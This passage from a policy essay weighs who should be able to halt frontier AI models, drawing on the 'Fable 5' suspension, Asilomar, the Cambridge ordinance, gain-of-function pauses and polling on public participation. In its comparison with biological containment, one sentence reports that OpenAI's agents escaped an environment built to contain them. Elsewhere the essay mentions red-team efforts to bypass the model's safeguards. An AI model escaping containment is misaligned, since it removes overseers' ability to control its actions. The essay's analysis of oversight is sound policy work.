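A government that decides on individual models needs people who can examine them. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, took part in the Fable 5 dispute, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but if its report is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that their secretary had treated as inadequate. A radiation authority would normally have such an assessment before it decided.

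The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, had also examined the safeguards before launch. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the institute, the US government, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to break them. None found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The narrower method that led to the order came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers. The official testers may still have been competent, since Anthropic expects every model to have narrow weaknesses. But the government had no agreed way to judge how serious such a weakness was, and Anthropic and several other companies began to draft a scale only afterwards.

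Money is another constraint. CAISI's budget is $15 million, a twentieth of what the company with the planned training run intends to spend on one model. The June order provided no new funds. In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service says it is unclear what resources the testing will have or which bodies should do the technical work. It adds that earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not require anyone to make the results public.

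Trump gave the NSA, not CAISI, the job of deciding which models are covered. The NSA employs skilled hackers and can probably judge the danger from hacking better than any civilian agency. But it has no comparable expertise in biology, and it is one of the most secretive parts of the government. The 30-day window is also too short for the larger studies of how much a model helps people do harm.

Anthropic has offered to fill part of the gap. It promised to assign technical staff to work with government evaluators and to give the evaluators a large amount of computing power for tests and research. This would help the evaluators understand the models, but they may find it harder to refuse a developer's next release if they rely on its engineers and chips.

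### Two opposite lessons

Opponents of state approval see the summer as proof that officials cannot be trusted with this power. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the free-market think tank R Street, argues that export controls work only where there are physical choke points, which software lacks. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that after the request to OpenAI, Sacks wrote that the United States would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". After the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, Sacks commented, "This is how you lose the AI race." But Sacks had presented the action against Anthropic as a reluctant last resort, so even a leading critic of approval wanted the government to be able to stop a model in some cases.

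Conner is at least as distrustful. He warns that the administration could secretly let the Republican Party use a new model before an election while keeping it from the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. He still concludes that Congress should give the executive temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a process. On the night it withdrew its models, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Some in the industry longed for a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

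The case for a statute is stronger because officials keep this power even if Congress does not pass one. Lutnick used a 2018 law that Congress passed without frontier models in mind, and the White House influenced OpenAI's launch without using any law. Opponents who want officials to stay out of releases would also need legislation, for example to establish that remote access to a model is not an export.

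The distrust still matters for what kind of power a statute should create. The main problem in June was that a few officials could act alone, in private and against one company. Congress would have to decide on a whole class of models in public, and could not easily single out a company that the Pentagon disliked. The episode is therefore a better argument against giving a minister wide discretion over individual releases than against letting the state decide which kinds of model may exist.

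A statute could also fail if it added a fair procedure but left officials their existing powers. A commerce secretary who expected to lose at a hearing could send another export-control letter, or someone at the White House could pressure the company by phone. Congress would have to make the new procedure the only way to stop a model on safety grounds, as the FRONTIER Act does for imminent catastrophic risks. It could deal with informal pressure by requiring officials to publish, within a few days, any request that a developer delay a model or limit who may use it.

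## What Asilomar and the gain-of-function pause show about who can halt research

The US government kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days without saying which kinds of model, if any, nobody should build. In biology, scientists and governments have halted whole classes of experiment for much longer. Molecular biologists stopped some of their own genetic experiments in 1974, and in 2014 the US government stopped paying for research that might make certain viruses more dangerous.

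### Eleven scientists ask their colleagues to stop

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was among the first to make it. A colleague, Robert Pollack, worried that genes from a tumour virus might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and endanger laboratory workers. Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, so he put off further experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

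Berg went on to chair a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose 11 members published a letter in the journal *Science* in July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), they asked scientists worldwide to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

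The signatories acknowledged acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. They included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had recently shown how to copy foreign genes in bacteria and so risked losing their lead. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's history, everyone observed the moratorium. Nobody could punish a laboratory that ignored it, but biologists make their careers by publishing, and a researcher who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the results without admitting it.

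### What Asilomar settled and what it left out

In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California, along with a few lawyers and 16 journalists. They had to decide whether to end the pause. Most of them agreed that the work should resume if the containment matched the estimated risk.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat at the bench. The highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air. For riskier experiments, researchers also had to use bacteria that could barely multiply outside the laboratory. For example, a biologist copying random pieces of monkey DNA in bacteria needed the third level and weakened bacteria, because primate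 DNA was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. With frog DNA, the second level was usually enough.

The participants at Asilomar kept part of the pause, agreeing that nobody should yet copy DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, copy genes for toxins, or grow more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

Most of the decisions at Asilomar were what radiation protection calls optimisation. The scientists who did the experiments decided how to make them safe and assumed that the technique was worth having. They came closer to judging some work unjustified when they drew up a short list of forbidden experiments, but they based the list on the containment then available and expected to revise it.

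*Scientific slop* (2026), a paper on AI-written text in genomics, complains that molecular biologists dominated the conference and that ethicists and the public were marginal. The summary statement supports part of this criticism. It covers accidents but does not mention biological weapons or changing human genes, and it defers the problems of large-scale use in industry, medicine and farming. The organisers knew of such questions. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025), participants at an earlier Asilomar meeting in 1973 had discussed the social and ethical implications of using viruses for genetic engineering, and Berg had corresponded with the bioethicist Leon Kass.

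The scientists were also protecting their freedom to govern themselves. *Trust in Science*, a study of later calls to ban the editing of inheritable human genes, quotes Berg's recollection that researchers "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". This fear helps explain why they kept the agenda narrow, though it doesn't mean their concern about safety was insincere.

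States dealt with weapons separately, through the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after the Asilomar conference. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) contrasts this treaty between states with the conference, which individual scientists organised.

### From a request to a condition of funding

On 23 June 1976 NIH replaced the Asilomar recommendations with stricter guidelines. NIH (1976) announced that the new guidelines would bind its own laboratories, grantees and contractors, and that it would send copies to about 25,000 of them. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, had taken advice from a committee that included specialists in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment, a wider group than had met at Asilomar.

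The guidelines numbered the levels of physical containment from P1 to P4 and graded the weakness of the bacteria from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, only one bacterium in 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. NIH could withdraw money from a researcher who broke the rules. Fredrickson also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment, which would let other scientists notice lapses.

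*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that the guidelines did not bind private companies, though most chose to follow them. Members of Congress proposed measures ranging from a total moratorium to licences for researchers and laboratories. Four committees held hearings in 1977, but no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. In 1980 a senator proposed a bill to make companies at least notify the government of their work, but it also failed.

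NIH soon relaxed the rules for a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of studies. It lowered the containment required for some experiments with the strain in January 1980 and exempted research with it in July 1981.

*Scientific slop* attributes the loosening to competitive pressure and concludes that Asilomar succeeded "rhetorically while failing substantively". Johnson's account points more to experience. By 1982 many people believed that the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated, and representatives of local biosafety committees had requested the 1981 exemption. Both explanations could be true, since companies had more reason to press for looser rules after the Supreme Court allowed patents on engineered organisms in June 1980. But NIH had begun loosening the rules before that ruling. In 1981 David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed making the guidelines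 voluntary, but NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding. They remain compulsory in revised form, and NIH did not publish a draft of a full replacement until August 2026 (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

Because the danger turned out to be small, Asilomar cannot show whether scientists would have kept up a halt on something that stayed dangerous for decades. They stopped for seven months, until they had a containment plan.

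### The city that imposed its own moratorium

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA in Cambridge, Massachusetts. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5–4 on 7 July 1976 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments. Five days earlier, Berg (1976) had written to the council that the research would bring far-reaching benefits. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), which was critical of the research, complained that Harvard had arranged the list of speakers for both sides and that the council had not restricted experiments with much less containment, which many scientists thought just as dangerous.

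The city manager, James Sullivan, then had to appoint a board to study the risks. He named eight residents, including a former mayor, a structural engineer, a public health nurse and an infectious disease doctor. A letter to the council explains that he decided against a panel of experts because scientists disagreed about the hazards, so it would be hard to find any without a preconceived view, and because some had an interest in continuing the work (City of Cambridge, 1976). The board met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site.

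Sullivan asked the board a safety question, whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. Nobody asked the residents whether the benefits justified the risk, although they may have considered it.

Strike, in *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*, reports that the council extended the moratorium in September, this time unanimously. In December 1976 the board recommended allowing P3 experiments with extra precautions, the most important being that they all use bacteria weakened to at least EK2. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, thought these precautions would be safe enough even for P4 work. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it, praised the board's "sober judgement". Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, also reports that the council extended the moratorium by another 30 days in January 1977. That affected the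 Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had some P3 laboratories ready, but not Harvard, which was still building its own.

On 7 February the council voted 9–0 to put the board's advice into law. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied to all recombinant DNA experiments in the city, whoever paid for them. A city committee had to review each proposal, and the ordinance forbade anything more hazardous than P3 work with EK2 bacteria. A violator could be fined $200 a day, and the city's health commissioner could close the laboratory.

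The National Library of Medicine's history says that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law, but the Cambridge ordinance did. The ordinance also closed the gap Congress had left, by requiring companies in Cambridge to obey the same rules as universities with NIH grants. Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance evidently did not drive the industry away, although companies had a strong reason to stay near Harvard and MIT.

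### The flu researchers' halt

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger abilities, and it is disputed when it may make a pathogen more dangerous. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

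In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced they would stop such work for 60 days. They extended the halt and ended it after a year, saying it had given governments time to review their rules. They still asked laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, to wait until the US government had set its conditions.

As in 1974, the people who halted the work also decided when to resume it. But unlike Berg's committee, they made resumption depend partly on governments.

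### The funding pause of 2014 and what replaced it

In October 2014 the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It could only ask privately funded researchers to stop. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, said in 2017 that the pause had at first stopped 21 projects and that NIH had later exempted 10 of them. An agency's head could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

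If nearly half the projects could resume, either the pause was too broad or the exemptions were too generous, and critics suspect the latter. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* alleges that in 2016 an NIH committee relied on assumptions, without deeper checks, when it let a proposal for coronavirus experiments in Wuhan go ahead. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group and a long-standing critic of such research, but it cites the agency's own emails. The pause was also structurally weak because NIH was deciding whether research it wanted to fund was too dangerous. British nuclear law, by contrast, requires the minister who decides whether a practice is justified to be separate from anyone who promotes it.

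NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, and The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017) reported that the agency had added an extra layer of review. Under the new framework, a health department panel weighed the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments, according to Reason (2025). The Biden administration issued another policy in 2024 to clarify which experiments needed this review. Reason notes that critics thought none of these policies restricted the most dangerous work.

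On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend "dangerous gain-of-function research". An NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine ended support for such projects by foreign organisations in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest until a new policy was in place. The order gave officials 120 days to write that policy, but they took more than 14 months.

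The policy that the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July is the nearest American equivalent to a minister rejecting a radiation practice. It states that in some "clear cases" the potential benefits of research do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research anywhere. It bans federal funding for experiments that could seriously harm society and that are intended to produce, or have a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers creating mirror organisms, microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life, which could in theory threaten all living things.

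The boundary of the banned class is unclear. A footnote tells readers to weigh an experiment's possible contribution to medicines against its possible harm to society. A researcher may therefore have to judge an experiment's benefits to find out whether the government has banned it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that the policy could prove both too lax and too strict, according to Huxiu. Forty projects that NIH suspended in 2025 remain paused, and about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

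Other microbiologists object to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who would rather invest in safe laboratories and training than risk prohibiting research that helps detect and treat disease. He in effect argues that the government should make this research safer rather than declare it unjustified.

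Experiments that might fall within the class go to a single independent review body, which has 90 days to advise the funding agency. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension will end once that body exists and agencies have issued their guidance, which was due in mid-November.

### Where control through funding stops

The 2026 policy attaches conditions to federal funding that also cover research the government does not pay for. A university that receives any federal funding for the life sciences must check all its research in the field and report dangerous privately funded work every year. If it breaks the rules, it may lose its current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. The policy strongly encourages companies that take no federal money to do the same, but does not require it. According to the policy, Congress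 would have to act before the government could stop all such research by American organisations.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out the same gap in new federal rules on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which apply only to government-funded science. Cambridge's ordinance, which covered everyone in the city, remains unusual fifty years after the first NIH guidelines.

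| Halt | Who decided | What it covered | How they enforced it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Eleven scientists, whose colleagues then agreed | Two types of experiment, worldwide | Pressure from other scientists | A conference that agreed on containment |
| Cambridge, 1976–77 | The city council | P3 and P4 experiments in the city, whoever paid | Good faith | A report by residents, followed by a city law with fines |
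| H5N1, 2012–13 | 39 flu researchers | Experiments on how H5N1 could spread between mammals | Pressure from other scientists | The researchers' own decision, after governments had reviewed their rules |
| US pause, 2014–17 | The White House | Federal funding for certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS | Withholding money | A new review procedure |
| US suspension, since May 2025 | The president | Federal funding for dangerous work on any pathogen | Withholding money | Guidance and a review body, though the banned class stays banned |

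In each of these cases, the people in charge resumed the research once they had a procedure for deciding which experiments could go ahead and under what conditions, without waiting for proof that the research was safe. The Sanders and Casar bill would end its pause on large training runs in a similar way, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence would require scientific consensus on safety first.

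### How far the cases carry over to AI

People who want to halt AI development have long cited biology. The open letter of March 2023 argued that society had paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, including gain-of-function research. *Scientific slop* draws the opposite lesson from Asilomar, arguing that the voluntary guidelines and disclosure rules for AI in science repeat the conference's mistake because they cover individual manuscripts but not the wider system that produces them. The paper is about scientific publishing, but its criticism also fits a safety framework that covers one company's models but not the race between companies.

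Berg himself doubted that the Asilomar approach would work again. In 2008 he wrote that such a conference would be much harder to organise, because most of the researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. He was writing about biology, but his objection applies more strongly to frontier AI, because companies employ most of the people who could stop the work.

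The biologists had something to lose by pausing. At the 1973 meeting, Francis Black of Yale complained that safety precautions would reduce the number of grants and slow the search for a cure for cancer. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. But a laboratory that waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a rival, and its most likely rivals had signed the letter. An AI developer that paused for as long could lose customers and investors to competitors that had not agreed to pause.

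Checking whether AI developers were keeping their word would also be harder. Biologists published their methods, so their colleagues could tell which experiments they had done. AI companies keep many of their methods secret, and would need outside evaluators or inspections of data centres to show that they had stopped. The task is easier in one respect, because far fewer companies can train a frontier model than there are laboratories that can alter a virus.

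The Asilomar scientists also had a technical solution. They could weaken a bacterium so that it almost never survived outside the laboratory but still copied DNA. AI developers have no equivalent, because a stolen model works as well on the thief's computers as on the developer's, and removing its most dangerous abilities may remove useful ones too. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that the company had built to contain them. Participants in an Asilomar for AI could still match containment to risk, but they could not yet measure how well containment works with a figure like one surviving bacterium in 100 million.

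The government pause applies even less well to frontier AI, because it worked by withholding funding. Most researchers could not continue once NIH stopped their grants. Frontier developers get their money from investors and customers, so a ban on federal research funding would barely affect them. The government could refuse to buy from a developer that broke a halt, but that is a weaker threat. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early 2026, the company continued to train and release more capable models.

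The closest substitute for a grant is access to advanced chips, which a government could withhold without funding any training. Exemptions would need more care than in the gain-of-function pause, when NIH could exempt 10 of 21 projects without giving the exempted scientists much power over the rest. If officials exempted even one AI developer from a pause, that company could use the time to pull ahead, and its rivals would have a strong reason to demand the same treatment.

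## What part the public should have in the decision

In 1976, eight residents of Cambridge spent four months deciding which genetic experiments were safe enough to allow in their city. Most people have had no comparable say over frontier models.

The argument for giving the public a part in the decision rests on legitimacy, the right to make a decision that binds or endangers others. It holds that people who bear a risk should have a say in whether anyone takes it. Someone who takes a dangerous job accepts the risk in return for pay, but the victims of an attack that a model made possible would never have agreed to the risk. Using a chatbot to write a letter does not mean agreeing that the next model should be built.

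Members of the public cannot each have a veto, because one person's refusal would be enough to stop any reactor or airline. Someone has to decide for them and needs the authority to do so. A company's board gets its authority from shareholders or, at Anthropic and OpenAI, partly from a trust or foundation that the public does not elect. A regulator gets its authority from a statute, which covers only what the legislature chose to decide. Congress, for example, did not have frontier models in mind when it passed the law that Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic.

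### Deciding, consulting and explaining

People who want democratic control of AI may mean that elected bodies should decide, that the public should be consulted, or that whoever decides must justify the decision to the public. The reasons for these demands differ, and meeting one does not meet the others.

The case for elected bodies is that every voter counts equally and can help remove a government that chooses badly. The case for consultation is that officials do not know what other people value or fear until they ask. Justification to the public draws on an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that political power is legitimate only when citizens with different outlooks could reasonably accept the grounds for using it. The claim that a model will make its developer's investors rich fails that test, but the claim that it should save more lives than it endangers could pass,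 even among people who doubt the estimate.

An elected president's administration produced the secret framework of August 2026 without consulting the public or publishing its reasons. Anthropic publishes its reasons for thinking its models' benefits justify their risks, but the public elected nobody involved. A company could also consult thousands of people and then ignore them. OpenAI holds that democratic governments must set the rules, which meets the demand for an elected decision but leaves open how those governments should consult the public or explain their decisions.

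### What radiation protection asks for

*Ethical foundations of the system of radiological protection* (2018), by Cho, Cantone and colleagues, was ICRP's first publication devoted to the ethics behind its system. It names four core values: doing good and avoiding harm, prudence, justice, and dignity. Dignity includes people's freedom to make informed decisions for themselves, which is why ICRP wants them to take part in decisions about radiation.

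Cho and colleagues add three procedural values. Accountability means that the people in charge must answer for their actions to everyone likely to be affected. Transparency means honest access to information about both the deliberations and the decision. Inclusiveness means that all those concerned can take part in discussion, deliberation and decision-making. This requires more than a chance to comment, but not necessarily a vote.

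The IAEA's *Justification of Practices, Including Non-Medical Human Imaging* gives a more practical reason for consultation. Radiation regulators are not experts on the benefits of a practice, so they need to hear from others. The amount of consultation should match the significance of the practice, up to a public inquiry. If a government wants to X-ray airline passengers for security, for example, it should consult members of the public who may be scanned, along with experts on civil liberties and ethics. It should then publish its decision and the reasons for it.

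British law requires less. Under regulations made in 2004, the minister must consult several named regulators but may choose whether to consult anyone else or hold an inquiry. The minister must also take whatever steps he or she considers appropriate to tell people about a proposed decision that is likely to affect them.

The UK environment department consulted the public on the Rolls-Royce reactor for eight weeks in late 2025. It asked only how to classify the design and whether the application contained enough information, and it excluded wider nuclear energy policy. The consultation received 50 responses, 40 of them from individuals. Some respondents wanted the definition to specify a site or a source of cooling water, but the minister kept it unchanged and explained why.

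The department had planned to consult again on a draft of the decision. It dropped the plan because it thought the evidence so clearly favoured the reactor that a second consultation "would not serve a useful purpose". The public therefore never got a formal chance to comment on how the minister weighed benefits against harms. Parliament did consider it, and the published decision answers objections chapter by chapter. In this case Britain did well at having elected politicians decide and at giving reasons, but poorly at consulting the public.

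If a consultation on frontier models copied the British consultation's questions, it would ask whether a model belonged to a new class and whether its developer had supplied enough information. Engineers are best placed to answer both. Ordinary people have more to contribute on whether the benefits are worth the danger, which the British consultation did not ask.

### What Americans tell pollsters

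Recent surveys, mostly in the United States, have come closer to asking that. Most Americans consistently say that AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center found that 63% said so in February 2026 (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC found 64% in October (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026).

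Support for a pause or a ban varies much more. In October 2025, 64% of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe, according to *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that only 30% think nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. After Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar announced their bill in September 2026, the progressive news site Common Dreams reported a poll in which more than two-thirds of voters agreed with it. But that same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

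The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) is the most useful survey for comparing policies because it made people choose between them. The institute, a think tank that favours regulation, questioned 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026. The respondents were volunteers from online panels, and their answers were weighted to match the electorate. The margin of error was 4.2 percentage points.

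| Survey | Respondents | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | US adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, at about the right pace or too slowly? | 63%, 19% and 2%; 16% not sure |
| Ortutay and Sanders, October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
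| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe? | Standards 66%, ban 21% |
| Same survey | Same | The same ban, or no regulation? | Ban 63%, no regulation 17% |
| Same survey | Same | Should companies hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
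| Same survey | Same | A formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch? | Review 68%, light touch 20% |

Respondents in these surveys tended to favor government approval of releases. They preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. In another survey, described in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*, 80% preferred to allow new models only after a government board had certified that the company properly accounted for extreme risks.

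None of these questions was about a licence to train. Support for government control also does not mean trust in the people now in government. Ortutay and Sanders report that 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and that few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Balara (2025) found in *Voters say go slow on AI development* that 8 in 10 registered voters favoured careful development, but that there was little agreement among them on who should regulate it.

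### Why the answers depend on the question

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 63% of voters chose a ban when the alternative was no rules, but 21% chose it when standards were offered, which voters preferred to either a ban or no rules. The institute interprets the 63% more as opposition to having no rules than as support for prohibition. When a poll question mentions only a pause, respondents have to imagine the alternative, and those who imagine no regulation are likely to support the pause.

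Which models the question covers also matters. A ban on anything "more powerful than today's" systems would stop the next ordinary upgrade, while a rule on AI "smarter than humans" seems to concern more distant systems. A voter could consistently want standards for the next model and a halt before superintelligence. That may explain part of the gap between the 21% who chose the ban and the 82% who wanted companies to demonstrate control first. But the second question only asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. People tend to agree with such statements, and this one mentioned no drawbacks, such as a delayed medicine or a Chinese lead.

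Other questions combine a policy with a goal that almost everyone shares. The proposal that won 80% support mentioned preventing biological weapons and cyberattacks, so some respondents may have been endorsing that aim more than the certification board. The poll Balara describes gave people a reason to choose moving fast, "to stay ahead of countries like China", but only 2 in 10 chose it over careful development.

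The answers a poll offers can also shift its result. Pew recorded 16% as not sure, and the October poll reported no such group. The share saying "too fast" was almost the same in both, but "about right" and "too slow" together were 14 points higher in October. Opinion may have changed in the eight months between the polls, or people without a firm view may have picked a milder answer when they had to choose.

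This makes it hard to apply the Statement on Superintelligence's condition of "strong public buy-in". The signatories do not say how to measure it, and whoever wrote the question could largely decide whether the public had agreed.

### Asking people after they have had time to think

A citizens' assembly brings together members of the public, usually chosen by lot to match the population in age, sex, education and region. They hear from and question experts, then write recommendations. A deliberative poll is similar but uses a larger group and surveys people before and after the discussion to show how information changes their views.

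Citizens' panels and deliberative polls have not yet had much influence on frontier AI. When Britain hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2023, the non-profit Connected by Data assembled a People's Panel on AI of 11 people chosen by lot, who followed and discussed the public events around the summit. They recommended a global body to govern AI, with citizens among its members, and a British system that put citizens at the centre of decisions. In the same year Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on how chatbots should behave, with about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants broadly accepted humanlike chatbots as long as users were told they were talking to an AI. Neither group was asked to decide which models anyone should be allowed to build.

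Eleven people are also too few to represent a country. If organisers draw them purely at random, there is about a 31% chance (0.9^11) that none of them holds a view shared by a tenth of the public. With 100 members, the chance is less than 1 in 30,000. A larger assembly costs more, but one that met for several weekends would cost a tiny fraction of a $300 million training run.

Whoever chooses the speakers and writes the briefing papers can steer an assembly, much as a pollster can steer a survey. A developer that ran an assembly on its own model would face the same suspicion that Harvard faced over the speakers in Cambridge, so the model's supporters and opponents should approve the evidence together. Voters do not elect the assembly's members and cannot remove them, which is a reason to have the assembly advise a legislature that must reply in public, rather than make the final decision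 itself.

### What the public can judge

The obvious objection to involving the public is that most people know too little about frontier models to tell whether a checkpoint result is alarming or a containment system is adequate, and that a confident but mistaken expert could mislead them. The members of the Cambridge board also knew little about genetics, yet even a leading opponent of the research praised their judgement.

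People may have to judge the facts as well as the values, rather than simply leave the facts to experts. Two people with the same values may want opposite policies if one puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 10 and the other at 1 in 10,000. Experts on AI disagree by that much, so an assembly cannot wait for them to agree on a number.

Members could instead say how much risk they would accept at each level of benefit. Evaluators would estimate the chance that the model enables an attack that kills 2,000 people, here 5%. The assembly would say whether new medicines expected to save several hundred lives made that risk acceptable, and at what probability its answer would change. Regulators need such an answer, and none of the American release proposals includes one. People's answers vary with whether the choice is described in lives lost or lives saved, so organisers would have to present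 it both ways and give members time to notice any inconsistency.

### People in other countries

An American assembly could not represent Brazilians or Kenyans, who would face many of the same dangers from an American model. According to what political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it, which for a model that could do damage anywhere means nearly everyone alive.

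Radiation protection has faced a smaller version of this problem. The IAEA notes that a country that scans travellers exposes people from other states to radiation, and advises governments to cooperate so that they accept similar practices. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a country planning a nuclear power station must notify any neighbour the station could seriously harm and let that neighbour's public comment, but the neighbour has no veto. A government deciding on a class of models could take comments from abroad in the same way, or several governments could put the same question to assemblies in their own countries. If an assembly in Nairobi rejected a class that one in Washington accepted, the American government could still approve it, but would have to explain why Americans should impose the risk on Kenyans.

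American voters might accept some cooperation of this kind. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported coordinating AI standards with allies and 26% opposed it. But allies are a small part of the world, and the question was not about whether foreigners should influence which models American companies build.

### Too slow for a model, but not for a class

Public participation takes time. The application for the Rolls-Royce reactor reached the UK government in July 2024, and Parliament finished considering it in July 2026, even though the department dropped one of the consultations. A developer that released a model every four months would release six in those two years. If an assembly took that long to consider each model, the developer would have replaced the model before the assembly finished.

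A citizens' panel could keep up with AI development if it were asked about classes of models and the conditions for building them. A legislature might ask it whether any company should build systems that can carry out most AI research without people and, if so, what the company must prove beforehand. The answer would apply to every developer until the approval expired or tests showed that models had capabilities beyond those the class covered. Members who had already studied the subject could then meet again within weeks, though they would need new information and a clear question.

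In Cambridge, the residents advised on general rules for copying genes and left individual proposals to a city committee, so they did not have to meet again for each experiment.
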